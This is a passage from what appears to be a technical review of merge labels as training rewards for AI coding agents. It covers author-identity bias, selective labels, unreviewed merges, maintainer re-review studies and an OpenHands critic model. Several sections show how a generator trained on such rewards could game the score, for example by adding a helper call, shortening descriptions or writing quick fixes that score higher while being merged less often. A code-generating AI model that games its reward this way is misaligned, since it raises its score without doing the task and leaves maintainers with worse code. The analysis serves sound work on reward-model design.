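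Qi and colleagues describe a case that comes close to a controlled comparison. Devin opened a PR in crewAI, a framework for building AI agents, to delete two lines that duplicated results in a prompt. The PR received an automated review comment but no approval, and Devin closed it for inactivity after eight days. Four weeks later, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved the change within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that. The project may have noticed the problem in the meantime, and one case doesn't show how often this happens. But a training set that included both PRs would give the same deletion opposite labels, 0 for Devin's and 1 for the developer's.

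### Gender and perceived race

The studies of personal identity compare PRs from different people rather than showing reviewers the same code under different names. *Gender differences and bias in open source* (2017) covers about 3.1 million GitHub PRs whose authors stated their gender on Google+, a social network. Projects merged 78.7% of women's PRs and 74.6% of men's. Among outsiders, who had no special rights in the project, the rates were 62.1% for women and 60.7% for men.

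*Code Reviews in Open Source Projects* (2022), a later summary of this research, also compares women whose profiles revealed their gender with women whose profiles were gender-neutral. Among outsiders, the women with revealing profiles had an acceptance rate 10.2% lower, while among insiders the rates were almost equal. This suggests bias, but women who keep their profiles neutral may also differ in experience or in the projects they choose. The gender data is also incomplete, because the researchers could identify only 35% of the GitHub users whose email addresses they had.

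*On the Relationship Between the Developer's Perceptible Race and Ethnicity* (2021) reports that submitters whom others would perceive as White had 6% to 10% higher odds of acceptance than those perceived as Hispanic or as Asian or Pacific Islander. At a 75% merge rate, this is a difference of one or two percentage points.

Insider status makes a much larger difference than gender. The totals in *Gender differences and bias in open source* imply that projects merged about 86% of insiders' PRs and 61% of outsiders'. Insider status is also easier for a model to detect from code. A generated patch has no male or female author, so a bias against women can affect its score only if women and men write noticeably different code. Insiders probably do write different code from outsiders, because they know the project.

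### How a model learns the author from the code

Suppose a project merges 90% of insiders' patches and 50% of outsiders', whatever the code does. Insiders use an internal helper function in 80% of their patches and outsiders in 20%, but the helper doesn't affect any merge decision. With 100 patches from each group, the project would merge 82 of the 100 patches that use the helper and 58 of the 100 that don't.

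| | Patches with the helper | Patches without it |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 72 of 80 merged | 18 of 20 merged |
| Outsiders | 10 of 20 merged | 40 of 80 merged |
| Both groups | 82 of 100 merged | 58 of 100 merged |

Within each group, the helper makes no difference. But if a developer removes the author's status from the input to make the reward fair, the model can learn only from the last row, so it scores patches with the helper 0.82 and patches without it 0.58. These scores are perfectly calibrated and have an AUC of 0.64, which is higher than code features alone achieved on Gerrit. More training data would only make the two scores more precise.

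If a generator then writes two patches with the helper and two without, group-relative training gives the first two an advantage of +1 and the others −1. If the author's status had been an input to the model, it would have added the same amount to every patch's score, and subtracting the group's average would have removed it. Without that input, the model includes part of the effect of status in the score it gives for using the helper. Subtracting the average doesn't remove that part, because only two of the patches use the helper.

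Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Let $y$ be 1 for a merged patch and 0 for an unmerged one, $x$ a property of the code, and $z$ the author's status. Suppose that

$$y = \alpha + \beta x + \gamma z + \varepsilon$$

where the error $\varepsilon$ is unrelated to $x$ and $z$. The coefficient $\beta$ is the effect of the property for a given kind of author. A regression that omits $z$ estimates a different coefficient:

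$$\tilde{\beta} = \beta + \gamma\delta, \qquad \delta = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(x,z)}{\operatorname{Var}(x)}$$

For a yes-or-no property, $\delta$ is the share of insiders among patches with the property minus their share among patches without it. In the example, $\beta$ is 0, $\gamma$ is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.4, and $\delta$ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The bias is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, the gap between 0.82 and 0.58.

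The bias can also hide the effect of a good property. Suppose tests raise the chance of a merge by 10 percentage points, but the share of insiders is 25 points lower among patches with tests, perhaps because maintainers require tests only from newcomers. With the same $\gamma$ of 0.4, the estimated effect is 0.10 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0, so including tests doesn't raise a patch's score.

A neural network that reads the whole diff has the same problem in a more general form. If insider status adds $\gamma$ to the chance of a merge whatever the code, the best prediction from the code alone is

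$$P(\text{merged} \mid \text{code}) = q(\text{code}) + \gamma\, P(\text{insider} \mid \text{code})$$

where $q$ is the chance that the project would merge the same code from an outsider. The network's score therefore includes a guess about the author. A stronger network can estimate $q$ better, but it can also recognise insiders better, and in the example a patch that looks certain to come from an insider gains the full 40 points.

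Qi and colleagues found a case of this bias in the length of PR descriptions. Across all agents, the median description had 271 words for rejected fixes and 97 for merged ones. A model trained on the descriptions without the agent's identity would learn to score short descriptions higher. But within each of Codex, Copilot and Devin, length made no detectable difference. Codex writes descriptions of about 40 words and has a high merge rate, while the other two write 250 to 400 words and have lower merge rates. A generator trained on that model's score would learn to write shorter descriptions, although these had no detectable benefit for any of the three agents.

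In Fan and colleagues' Gerrit data, changes with longer descriptions had a slightly higher merge rate in two of the three projects. A longer description can therefore raise the score from a model trained on one dataset and lower the score from a model trained on another, depending partly on who wrote the long descriptions.

### What each remedy assumes

The table shows how many percentage points the helper adds to a patch's score under different remedies. The middle column uses the example above. In the last column, the helper actually raises the chance of a merge by 10 points, from 85% to 95% for insiders and from 45% to 55% for outsiders. The ideal result is therefore 0 in the middle column and 10 in the last.

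| Remedy | Useless helper | Helper worth 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the author's status | 24 | 34 |
| Train with the status, then fix it when scoring | 0 | 10 |
| Do the same when one status in ten is wrong | 11 | 21 |
| Compare only patches by the same author | 0 | 10 |
| Remove everything that predicts the status | 0 | 0 |

Deleting identity inputs keeps identity out of the score only if identity has no effect on merges or the remaining inputs reveal nothing about it. Neither is likely. For example, 82% of Codex's performance fixes and 93% of Devin's include a note that an agent generated the PR, compared with 2% of Copilot's. Removing the agent's name from the input leaves these notes in the text. A developer could remove them too, but the length and layout of the description would still indicate which agent wrote it.

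**Fixing identity at scoring time** means training the model on both code and author status, then giving every generated patch the same status. In the example, a patch scores 0.90 as an insider's and 0.50 as an outsider's, whether or not it uses the helper. Averaging the two scores, weighted by group size, gives 0.70 for every patch. Nobody has to decide whether the generator is an insider, because only the comparison between its patches matters.

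This remedy needs enough insiders who don't use the helper and enough outsiders who do. If only insiders used it, the data couldn't separate the helper's effect from the effect of being an insider. The model must also attribute the insider effect to insider status, and a network might still attribute part of that effect to the helper if the two nearly always occur together.

The recorded status must also be accurate. If it is wrong for one author in ten, at random, almost half of the original bias returns, because the model can still use the helper to guess who the real insiders are. GitHub's field for an author's association with a repository may have a worse fault, the leakage that Dey and Mockus suspected. Qi and colleagues found that the odds of a merge were a tenth as high for accounts with no recorded association, and leakage may explain some of that difference.

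Even with accurate data, the choice of the fixed value affects the ranking. Qi and colleagues found that raising the share of deleted lines in a fix from 0.1 to 0.4 nearly doubled the odds of a merge in repositories that had merged between 40% and 91% of earlier agent PRs. They found no clear effect in repositories that had merged fewer. A developer who scored every patch as if it were going to a repository that rejects most agent PRs would therefore get a reward that depends less on the code. It would be better to assume a repository in the 40% to 91% range, where merge decisions vary more with the patch.

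**Comparing changes by the same author** removes the effect of any author trait that stays constant, recorded or not. The pairwise loss described for Mathlib works this way. This method leaves less usable data, because authors whose patches all had the same outcome contribute no pairs. In the study by Qi and colleagues, only 74 of the 582 repositories had both merged and rejected performance fixes.

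In 50 of those 74 repositories, merged fixes had a higher average deleted-line share than rejected ones, and in 23 they had a lower one, so this property of the code still predicts merges within a single project. Qi and colleagues also drew 40 pairs of one merged and one rejected fix, each pair from a single repository and agent. They gave Claude Opus, a language model from Anthropic, the titles, descriptions, file lists and parts of the diffs, with the outcomes removed, and asked which fix it would merge. It chose the merged fix in 33 pairs. Always choosing the fix with the higher deleted-line share would have been right in 24, and always choosing the smaller fix in 23.

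This suggests that a model can recover information about merges from the change itself. With 40 pairs, the true success rate could be from about 67% to 93%, but even the lower end is well above chance. The main reservation is that the two fixes in a pair solved different problems, so some of the successes may come from recognising which problem was worth solving. That wouldn't help to rank four patches for one bug.

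Same-author comparisons also assume that the author's standing doesn't change, but it often does. Maintainers merged 37% of the fixes from agents new to their repository and 70% of those from agents with at least 20 earlier merges. If a human author starts using the helper while gaining the maintainers' trust, the later patches will both use the helper and be merged more often, and the original bias returns. Using only pairs close together in time reduces this problem.

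Comparing versions within a single PR controls for even more, since the author, the task and usually the reviewers are the same. But this assumes that the accepted version is better than the earlier one. Reviewers may demand changes from a stranger that they wouldn't ask of a colleague, and the model would then learn to treat those changes as improvements.

**Adversarial removal** tries to erase the author from what the network extracts. An encoder $f$ turns the code $x$ into a list of numbers. One classifier, $g$, predicts the merge outcome $y$ from these numbers, while a second one, $h$, tries to guess the author's status $z$. Training pursues both aims at once:

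$$\min_{f,g}\,\max_{h}\; L_{\text{merge}}\big(g(f(x)),\,y\big) - \lambda\, L_{\text{author}}\big(h(f(x)),\,z\big)$$

The second classifier is trained to predict the author's status from the encoder's output, while the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail and still keep the information $g$ uses to predict merges. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy on merges the developer will give up to remove information about status. The author's status is needed only during training, not when the model scores code.

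In the example, the helper reveals a lot about the author, so the encoder has to discard it and every patch scores 0.70. That score is wrong if the helper is worth 10 points, and right only if the helper is useless. Adversarial removal assumes that no feature that distinguishes insiders' code also makes it better. If insiders write more tests, for example, the encoder may have to discard some information about tests. The erasure may also be incomplete, because a stronger classifier can sometimes find traces that $h$ missed. Developers can check for this by training a new classifier on the finished encoder's output.

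No study of the merge predictors described so far tested adversarial removal or a fixed identity to produce a reward. The evidence for any of these remedies on merge data comes mainly from comparisons within one agent or repository.

### When reputation is good evidence

A maintainer may have good reason to trust a known author. In the CSV library, an insider may have tried a patch on files that aren't in the test suite, may know which other functions depend on the reader, and will probably be around to fix later problems. The diff shows little of this, so the author's record gives the maintainer extra information. Some of $\gamma$ may therefore reflect real quality, and a tool that sorts a review queue should use it.

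Even if maintainers' trust in insiders is fully deserved, it doesn't justify rewarding a code generator for calling the helper. Suppose insiders' patches are merged more often only because insiders test them more carefully. The helper is then good evidence of careful testing in past patches, but adding a call to it doesn't make the generator test anything. A reward has to reflect what a property contributes to the patch, and in this case the helper contributes nothing.

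Insiders' habits may also be good. The helper might open files with the correct text encoding, and a project is easier to maintain when all its code opens files the same way. In that case, $\beta$ is positive and the generator should learn to use the helper. To test this, a developer can check whether the same author's patches do better with the helper, or ask maintainers to compare otherwise identical patches. Deleting the author's status would exaggerate the helper's benefit, and adversarial removal would hide it.

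It is hard to tell from existing data how much of the distrust of agents is deserved. Qi and colleagues re-ran 23 rejected fixes that claimed a measured improvement and confirmed the improvement in only 6. A maintainer who doubted such claims would usually have been right, although most of the tests used workloads that the researchers' own agent had built. Of 30 merged fixes, 18 met the researchers' standard for improvement. The two groups came from different kinds of PRs and went through different tests, so the difference in success rates doesn't show that maintainers can recognise fixes that work.

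*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged agent PRs with the same number of merged human PRs in Python projects. The agents' PRs were about as likely to introduce bugs as the human ones, or less likely. The agents' code may have been just as good from the start, and maintainers too suspicious of it, or agents may have submitted more bad code that careful reviewers kept out. To tell which, we would need to know how the rejected PRs would have performed.

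When a developer uses the score to pick the best of a few drafts, a call to the helper may be a sign that the generator read the project's code before writing the patch. But if training rewards that call directly, the generator can learn to make it in every draft, whether or not it has read anything else.

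## Which code changes get a merge label and which never do

Every merge predictor described so far was trained on changes that a developer submitted, a maintainer accepted or rejected, and a researcher kept in the dataset. A code generator in training produces thousands of attempts, many of which no developer would submit. So even if reputation had no effect on merging, a score learned from merge records might not apply to the generator's patches.

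A change passes five filters before it becomes a training example.

| Filter | What drops out | What a predictor cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
| The author submits the change | Drafts that the author discarded, often because they failed tests | How much worse a broken patch is than a working one |
| Automated checks run | Versions that the author withdraws or repairs after a failure | How a maintainer would weigh a failed check against other qualities |
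| Someone decides on it | PRs that stay open, and any real judgement on PRs that people merge or close unread | What a reader would have objected to |
| The platform records the decision correctly | Merges made outside GitHub's own merge function | The preferences of projects that merge this way, because their accepted changes carry the label 0 |
| The dataset builder keeps it | Small projects, open PRs, projects with few rejections | What those projects accept |

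### Patches that nobody submits

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes the general problem. When a judge denies bail, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have offended if released. A model trained on released defendants therefore estimates the risk among people a judge thought safe to release, not among all defendants.

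For code, let $x$ be everything the model can read about a change. Let $S=1$ if the author submits it, and $M=1$ if a maintainer would merge it once submitted. The merge record only supports an estimate of $P(M=1 \mid x, S=1)$, while a reward model needs $P(M=1 \mid x)$, which also covers the drafts that nobody submitted:

$$P(M{=}1 \mid x) = P(M{=}1 \mid x, S{=}1)\,P(S{=}1 \mid x) + P(M{=}1 \mid x, S{=}0)\,P(S{=}0 \mid x)$$

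Suppose developers fix a CSV bug in two ways, one quick and one careful. They submit only drafts that pass the tests, so failing drafts never get a merge label, even though maintainers would reject all of them. The model can tell the two approaches apart, but it can't tell from a diff whether a draft passes the tests.

| Approach | Drafts | Passed and submitted | Merged | $P(M{=}1 \mid x, S{=}1)$ | $P(M{=}1 \mid x)$ |
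|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick fix | 100 | 40 | 32 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Careful fix | 100 | 90 | 63 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

A predictor trained on the submitted patches scores the quick fix higher, and it is perfectly calibrated for patches that human authors submit. But when it is used as a reward model, it also scores a generator's failed patches, which a human author would have discarded before submitting. If the generator learns to write quick fixes, its average score rises from 0.70 to 0.80 while the share of its patches that a maintainer would merge falls from 63% to 32%.

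Adding the test result to the model's input doesn't help if every training example has the same result. A decision tree can't split on a feature that never varies, so it would give a failing patch the same score as an otherwise identical passing one. For this reason, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, kept PRs that failed automated checks in their dataset of merge decisions. For MathlibPR, by contrast, Xie and colleagues kept only versions that had compiled.

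Developers do submit some failing patches, but these are an unrepresentative sample. Spangher and colleagues ran the projects' tests on 51,695 PRs from 604 repositories and found that only 1.8% broke a test that had passed before. Projects rejected 19.4% of the PRs that broke a test, compared with 15.4% overall. In comparisons within repositories, breaking a test raised the odds of rejection by a factor of only about 1.7. Some of the failures probably come from unreliable tests. Others may be deliberate, because a PR that changes how a function behaves will break the old tests until someone updates them. Patch D breaks a test because it is wrong, but a predictor trained on these PRs would hardly lower its score.

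PRs from AI agents may be more informative in this respect, because agents seem less careful about what they submit. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) compares merged and unmerged PRs among the 33,596 agent PRs that Yoshioka and colleagues also used. The number of failed checks on the last commit separates the two groups with an AUC of 0.62, and each additional failed check is associated with about 15% lower odds of a merge.

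### Merges without a recorded review

A merge label is supposed to reflect a maintainer's judgement, but often there is no sign that anyone exercised it. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61.4% of the same 33,596 agent PRs. Only AI reviewers commented on 58.8% of the reviewed PRs, so a person took part in the recorded review of 16% of the total. In repositories that received both agent and human PRs, people took part in reviewing similar shares of each, 30% of the agent PRs and 31% of the human ones.

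Someone may have read the code even if there is no record of it. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports that 28.3% of agent PRs merged less than a minute after they were opened, and 42.9% of Codex PRs did. The operator whose account Codex uses may have read the diff before opening the PR. In that case, the operator made the real decision at the first filter, and the drafts they rejected left no trace on GitHub.

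The amount of review also changes over time. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller et al., 2026) followed agent PRs in a different set of repositories. Over 50% of merged agent PRs had no human review in mid-2025, but only about 12% had none in February 2026, slightly below the stable rate of 14% for human PRs. AIDev, the source of most of the agent data in this field, covers January to July 2025, so many of its merge labels come from the period with the least review. Even in the later data, the reviewer is often not independent. In an average project, the PR's own author was the only person to examine 40.1% of merged agent PRs and 21.5% of merged human PRs.

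Merge rates also vary with who reviews a PR. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), which covers 3,109 agent PRs, reports that projects merged 45.2% of those that only review bots had commented on and 68.4% of those that only people had reviewed. Maintainers may ignore PRs they already consider unpromising, or a PR may go unmerged because no person took an interest. In the second case, a predictor would learn to give low scores to changes that no person judged.

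Some PRs never get a decision, and researchers treat them differently. Ehsani and colleagues counted open PRs as unmerged, as did Yoshioka and colleagues, while Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, left them out. Both datasets contain about 2,140 merged PRs from GitHub Copilot, but its merge rate is 43% when open PRs count as unmerged and 55% when they are left out. A developer who counts open PRs as rejections trains the model to score code as bad because the decision on it was slow.

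### Why projects closed 353 agent PRs

In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 717 PRs from projects with at least 500 stars to test how well the labels reflect the agents' work. Two annotators independently examined each PR's comments, commits and check results. They sorted the 353 rejected PRs into three groups.

| Reason for the rejection | PRs | Share |
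|---|---|---|
| Failure by the agent, such as failing tests or a reviewer's comment that the change does not work | 126 | 35.7% |
| Workflow, such as a duplicate, an inactive PR or a test submission | 110 | 31.2% |
| No observable reason | 117 | 33.1% |

The reasons for rejection depend strongly on the agent. Agent failures account for 48% of rejected Codex PRs but only 24% of rejected Devin PRs, which were more often closed for workflow reasons. Devin closes its own PRs after a week without activity.

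Of the 364 merged PRs, 79.1% had no visible revisions in response to feedback. In 7.7%, the agent revised its code after a reviewer commented, and in another 7.7%, a reviewer added commits before merging. Labelling the first version "merged", as Fan and colleagues did, would therefore reward some code that a person had to repair.

Peralta and colleagues call their dataset human-reviewed because they removed 1,249 PRs on which only bots had commented. That label overstates the amount of review, since projects closed some of the remaining PRs without comment. Nakashima and colleagues, who relied on review discussions, found no stated reason for 67.9% of 654 rejected PRs. The share was 62.4% among the human PRs in their sample, so unexplained rejections are common for those too. A few of the PRs were never meant to be merged; one author opened a PR just to see how Copilot would handle a task.

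Ehsani and colleagues read another sample of unmerged agent PRs, of which 562 were still accessible. They found no meaningful human interaction in 41%, and 25% duplicated other work. Failed builds or tests accounted for 18%, and incorrect or incomplete code for only 6%. All three studies suggest that the label 0 often doesn't mean that a maintainer found a fault in the code. Because they all used AIDev, their agreement is weaker confirmation than three separate datasets would give.

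This limits the AUC that any model could reach by judging code alone. Suppose a model ranks every failed patch below every merged one, and suppose the code in workflow rejections is as good as merged code. The model would then order a workflow rejection and a merged patch correctly half the time. If all the unexplained rejections in Peralta's sample were failures by the agent, the highest possible AUC would be $0.69 \times 1 + 0.31 \times 0.5$, or 0.84. If none of them were, it would be 0.68. The true limit could be higher, because workflow rejections may include bad code too.

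### Errors in the record and in the dataset

Other labels are wrong because they mark merged PRs as rejected. Some projects use a bot called Bors to merge changes after testing them, and GitHub then shows the PR as closed. Spangher and colleagues found 66 PRs with "merged by Bors" in the title that their data listed as rejected, and corrected them along with PRs that matched similar patterns. *Influence of Technical and Social Factors for Introducing Bugs* (2018) cites an earlier warning that most merges happened outside GitHub's merge function. That was probably truer of older PRs than of recent ones, but many merge predictors were trained on older PRs. These errors cluster by project. If a bot merges everything in a project, a model can learn to give low scores to code in that project's ordinary style.

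The dataset builder's choices, such as the minimum star count, also change the labels' base rate. Among closed agent PRs in AIDev, about 77% were merged in projects with at least 100 stars, but only 61% in projects with at least 500. Part of the drop occurs because Codex, the agent with the highest merge rate, accounts for a smaller share of PRs in the more popular projects.

Dataset builders can also introduce false patterns. Spangher and colleagues had collected some rejected PRs in separate batches that contained no merged PRs. About half of the recorded test breakages came from those batches, so breaking a test appeared to quadruple the odds of rejection. They withdrew that result after removing the batches. For a balanced version of the dataset, they also required at least ten merged and ten rejected PRs per repository. This is sensible for comparisons within a project, but it excludes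 projects that reject almost nothing, so a model trained on that version can't learn from their maintainers' decisions.

### Four maintainers judge 296 agent patches

A developer can obtain some of the missing labels by asking maintainers to judge patches. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study in which four active maintainers did this for their own projects. Two maintained scikit-learn, one Sphinx and one pytest, all Python projects in SWE-bench Verified. Five models from Anthropic and OpenAI wrote the 296 patches, which covered 95 issues. The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub without being told who or what had written them, and either accepted each one or requested changes.

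Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers accepted roughly a third to a half of these, depending on the model. To find out how strict the maintainers were, METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted 68%. Measured against this baseline, about half of the test-passing agent patches would not be merged. The maintainers objected to some for poor code quality, but others broke code elsewhere in the project or failed to fix the issue, and the tests had not caught these failures.

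These labels suit a reward model better than merge records do, because they describe raw attempts by code generators, often several for the same issue, with no author's reputation attached. But they differ from merge labels. A maintainer who requests changes often merges the revised version later, and METR gave the agents no chance to revise. The maintainers also worked without automated checks, and METR told them not to penalise missing tests, which favoured the agents. The newest model was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025, so the acceptance rate is weak evidence about current agents.

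### How accurate a predictor can be

The 68% also measures how reliable a merge decision is. Maintainers had originally accepted all 47 human patches, but when maintainers reviewed them again, they accepted about two-thirds. With so few patches, the true rate could be from about 54% to 80%.

Let $p$ be the share of a project's maintainers who would accept a given patch. Even given the exact value of $p$, a predictor would be right about a single maintainer's decision at most $\max(p, 1-p)$ of the time. If $p$ were 0.68 for every human patch, no predictor could be right about more than 68% of the second decisions on average. But if today's maintainers all agreed on which 68% of the patches to accept, and rejected the rest because standards have changed, a predictor could learn the new standard and be right every time. METR's data are not enough to distinguish these cases, because the two scikit-learn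 maintainers divided the patches between them instead of judging the same ones.

The maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, which suggests that many disagreements were over final details. They may also have been stricter than usual because the automated checks were missing and the issues were old.

Disagreement of this kind lowers the AUC even for a perfect ranking. Suppose half of the patches in a test set have $p = 0.68$ and the other half have $p = 0.10$. A reward model that scores every patch in the first half above every patch in the second has an AUC of only 0.80, because some of the better patches are labeled 0 by chance and a few of the worse ones are labeled 1.

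Labels that put a low ceiling on accuracy can still be useful for training. Random errors average out over many examples, so a model can learn that one kind of patch has a 68% chance of being merged and another a 10% chance, and rank them correctly. But if operators regularly merge their own agent's tests without reading them, the error is consistent, and more data will only reinforce the model's high scores for such tests. Unreliable labels also can't explain all of the weak results so far. Spangher and colleagues built a model from features that a language model scored by reading the diff, such as whether a change includes relevant tests. Its AUC within repositories was 0.577, well below the ceilings calculated here, though those ceilings come from different PRs.

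### Correcting for the missing labels

Inverse-probability weighting is the standard correction for a sample that isn't random. Each labelled example gets the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{P(S{=}1 \mid x)}$$

so that rarely submitted kinds of change count for more. Suppose the test result is part of $x$, and that authors submit 3 of the 60 failing quick fixes, all of which maintainers reject. Each of the 3 gets a weight of 20 and stands in for 20 drafts. The weighted merge rate of quick fixes is then 32 out of 100, which is correct.

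The weighting formula requires every kind of change to have some chance of submission, a condition called positivity. If developers submit none of the failing drafts, there are no examples of them to weight. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that positivity rarely holds when people decide which cases receive a label, because people consistently exclude the clearest cases.

A second problem with weighting is that discarded code drafts usually leave no record, so nobody can estimate how likely an author was to submit them. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested their ideas on calls to a child-protection hotline, where they could estimate the probability of an investigation because the hotline kept records of calls that staff decided not to investigate.

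The few failing patches that authors do submit may also differ from the ones they don't. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that weighting and similar corrections work only if the data include everything that influenced both the selection and the outcome. An author may submit a patch that breaks a test because they know the test is out of date. In Spangher and colleagues' data, projects accepted about 80% of the PRs that broke a test. Giving such PRs a weight of 20 would train a reward model to treat test failures as mostly harmless. Weighting is better suited to the later filters. For example, open PRs remain visible, so a developer can estimate which kinds receive a decision.

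Another approach treats closed PRs as unlabelled instead of bad. Suppose maintainers merge only good patches, but lose a fixed share of them to duplicates, inactivity and the like, so that each good patch has a chance $c$ of being merged. Then

$$P(\text{merged} \mid x) = c\,P(\text{good} \mid x)$$

Dividing a predictor's score by $c$ gives the probability that a patch is good. In Peralta's sample, $c$ would be about 0.85 if all the workflow rejections involved good code, and about 0.73 if the unexplained rejections did too. If $c$ is the same for every code change, the division doesn't affect the ranking, so it matters only for a filter with a fixed cutoff. If $c$ varies between code changes, the ranking is wrong as well. For instance, easy bugs probably get more duplicate fixes, so a good patch for an easy bug would score too low.

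A developer could also keep only rejections that come with a reason. Nakashima and colleagues tested simple rules for filtering out unexplained ones, such as dropping PRs that their author closed within a week. That rule's F1, averaged over explained and unexplained rejections, was 0.69, so it would leave many uninformative labels and discard some useful ones.

For patches that fail tests, adding labels works better than reweighting. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose that where experts almost always exclude a kind of case, the developer should accept their judgement as the label. Applied to code, this means generating failing patches and labelling them 0. In METR's study, maintainers looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found that only one issue had a patch the tests had wrongly rejected. METR did not choose these patches at random, but the result suggests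 that such labels would usually be right where the tests are as carefully checked as those in SWE-bench Verified.

The same approach shows why a predictor's accuracy on past PRs can be misleading. In a partly simulated version of the hotline data, a model trained only on investigated calls did badly on the calls that staff had confidently screened out. The fault appeared only when the researchers added those calls to the test set.

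If tests already block failing patches, the remaining gap consists of patches that pass but that few people would ever submit, such as Patch C, which alters the user's file in order to read it. Past PRs may contain nothing like it, and neither weights nor tests can replace a maintainer's judgement. This makes the labels hard to get, and critics trained on records of agents at work face a similar shortage. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) addresses a comparable problem in predicting patients' neurological recovery. It uses standard measures where the outcome is certain and experts' estimates where it is not, and evaluates the two groups separately. For a merge predictor, this would mean reporting one AUC for past PRs and another for test-passing patches from the generator, labelled by maintainers.

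## A critic trained on merges and surviving code

OpenHands collects merge labels from its users' work with coding agents. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used these labels to train a critic, a reward model that takes as input the whole record of an agent's work, not only the final patch. They present the critic as a way to choose among attempts and as a reward for reinforcement learning, which makes their work the most direct test so far of merges as supervision for a reward model.

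An earlier OpenHands critic learned from unit tests. According to OpenHands' *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model*, using it to choose among five attempts raised the share of solved tasks from 60.6% to 66.4%. But most real sessions have no unit tests, and OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports that critics trained only on benchmarks did poorly on its users' sessions.

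### From a merged PR to a labelled segment

In a benchmark, an agent receives one request and works alone, and then tests check the result. A real user might ask for a fix, reject it, ask for a smaller one, and edit the result by hand. Wang and colleagues therefore divide each conversation into segments. A segment starts with a user's message, includes the agent's actions and their results, and ends when the agent says it has finished.

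The outcome comes later and applies to the whole PR. To link a segment to that outcome, Wang and colleagues search the output of the agent's commands for the identifiers of commits the agent created, and match these with the commits in the PR. If the evidence is ambiguous, they leave the segment without a survival label. Every segment linked to a PR inherits the PR's merge label, even if someone later threw away the segment's code.

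Code survival is meant to assign credit more precisely. For segment $s_i$ with commits $C_i$,

$$\text{survival}(s_i) = \frac{\sum_{c \in C_i} \text{lines of } c \text{ in the final diff}}{\sum_{c \in C_i} \text{all lines of } c}$$

where the lines are those that a commit adds or modifies. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix the CSV library, and the agent first submits something like patch B, the rewrite of the whole reader. The user objects, the agent makes the smaller fix, and a reviewer changes two of its lines before the merge.

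| Segment | Lines added or modified | Lines in the final diff | Survival | Merge label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites the whole reader | 420 | 4 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Corrects only the loop and adds a test | 14 | 12 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Adds a line to the list of changes | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |

The merge label is the same for the unwanted rewrite and the good fix. Their survival scores differ, although the least important segment scores best. How a developer turns the fraction of surviving lines into a label also matters a lot. Wang and colleagues tried three versions. The first counted a segment as a success only if all its lines survived, which makes the good fix a failure. The second counted it as a success if at least half its lines survived. In the third, the critic predicted the fraction itself.

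Survival is also a biased measure. It favors the last segment of a PR, because the agent doesn't overwrite that segment later. Since the method matches lines by file path and text, renaming a file makes its lines appear lost. A segment that only deletes code has no lines to count, even though fixes with more deletions were more likely to be merged in Qi and colleagues' data.

Other researchers use "survival" for different quantities. *SWE-chat* (2026) measures how much of an agent's net output the user kept unchanged in a commit, whether or not a PR followed. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) measures how long lines stay unmodified after a merge. OpenHands' measure ends at the merge, so a line that a maintainer deletes a week later still counts as surviving.

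### Twenty-four behavioural rubrics

OpenHands' data contain 151,837 segments from 38,241 conversations. Only 9,750 segments (6%) have a merge label and 5,349 (4%) a survival label. To use the rest, Wang and colleagues wrote 24 rubrics, questions about a segment that an annotator can answer without knowing the outcome.

- Thirteen concern the agent's behaviour, such as whether it misunderstood the request, skipped reasonable tests, repeated a failed action at least three times, or added features that nobody had asked for.
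- Nine concern the user's reply, such as its overall sentiment and whether the user corrected the agent or asked it to undo its work.
- Two concern technical failures, one for those the agent caused and one for those it didn't.

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, answered the rubrics for the segments. It could see the user's next message, if there was one, but not whether the PR was merged. Nobody checked its answers against human annotations on a large scale, so the critic also learns any errors o3 made.

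The critic starts from Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, and has one output for success and others for the rubrics. In outline, its loss for segment $i$ is

$$L_i = m_i\,\ell(\hat{y}_i, y_i) + \lambda \sum_{k} \ell(\hat{r}_{ik}, r_{ik})$$

Here $y_i$ is the outcome, $r_{ik}$ is o3's answer to rubric $k$, the hats mark the critic's predictions, $\ell$ is a measure of error such as cross-entropy, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the rubrics. $m_i$ is 1 if the segment has an outcome label and 0 otherwise. For an unlabelled segment the first term is zero, but the rubrics still train the layers that the success and rubric outputs share. If those layers learn to recognise skipped tests, the success output can use that information too.

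Once trained, the critic takes about a second per segment, compared with 17 seconds for o3. It accepts at most 64,000 tokens and drops the beginning of anything longer. A tenth of the segments exceed 69,000 tokens, and the part dropped from those may include the user's request.

### Bad behaviour that barely affects the outcome

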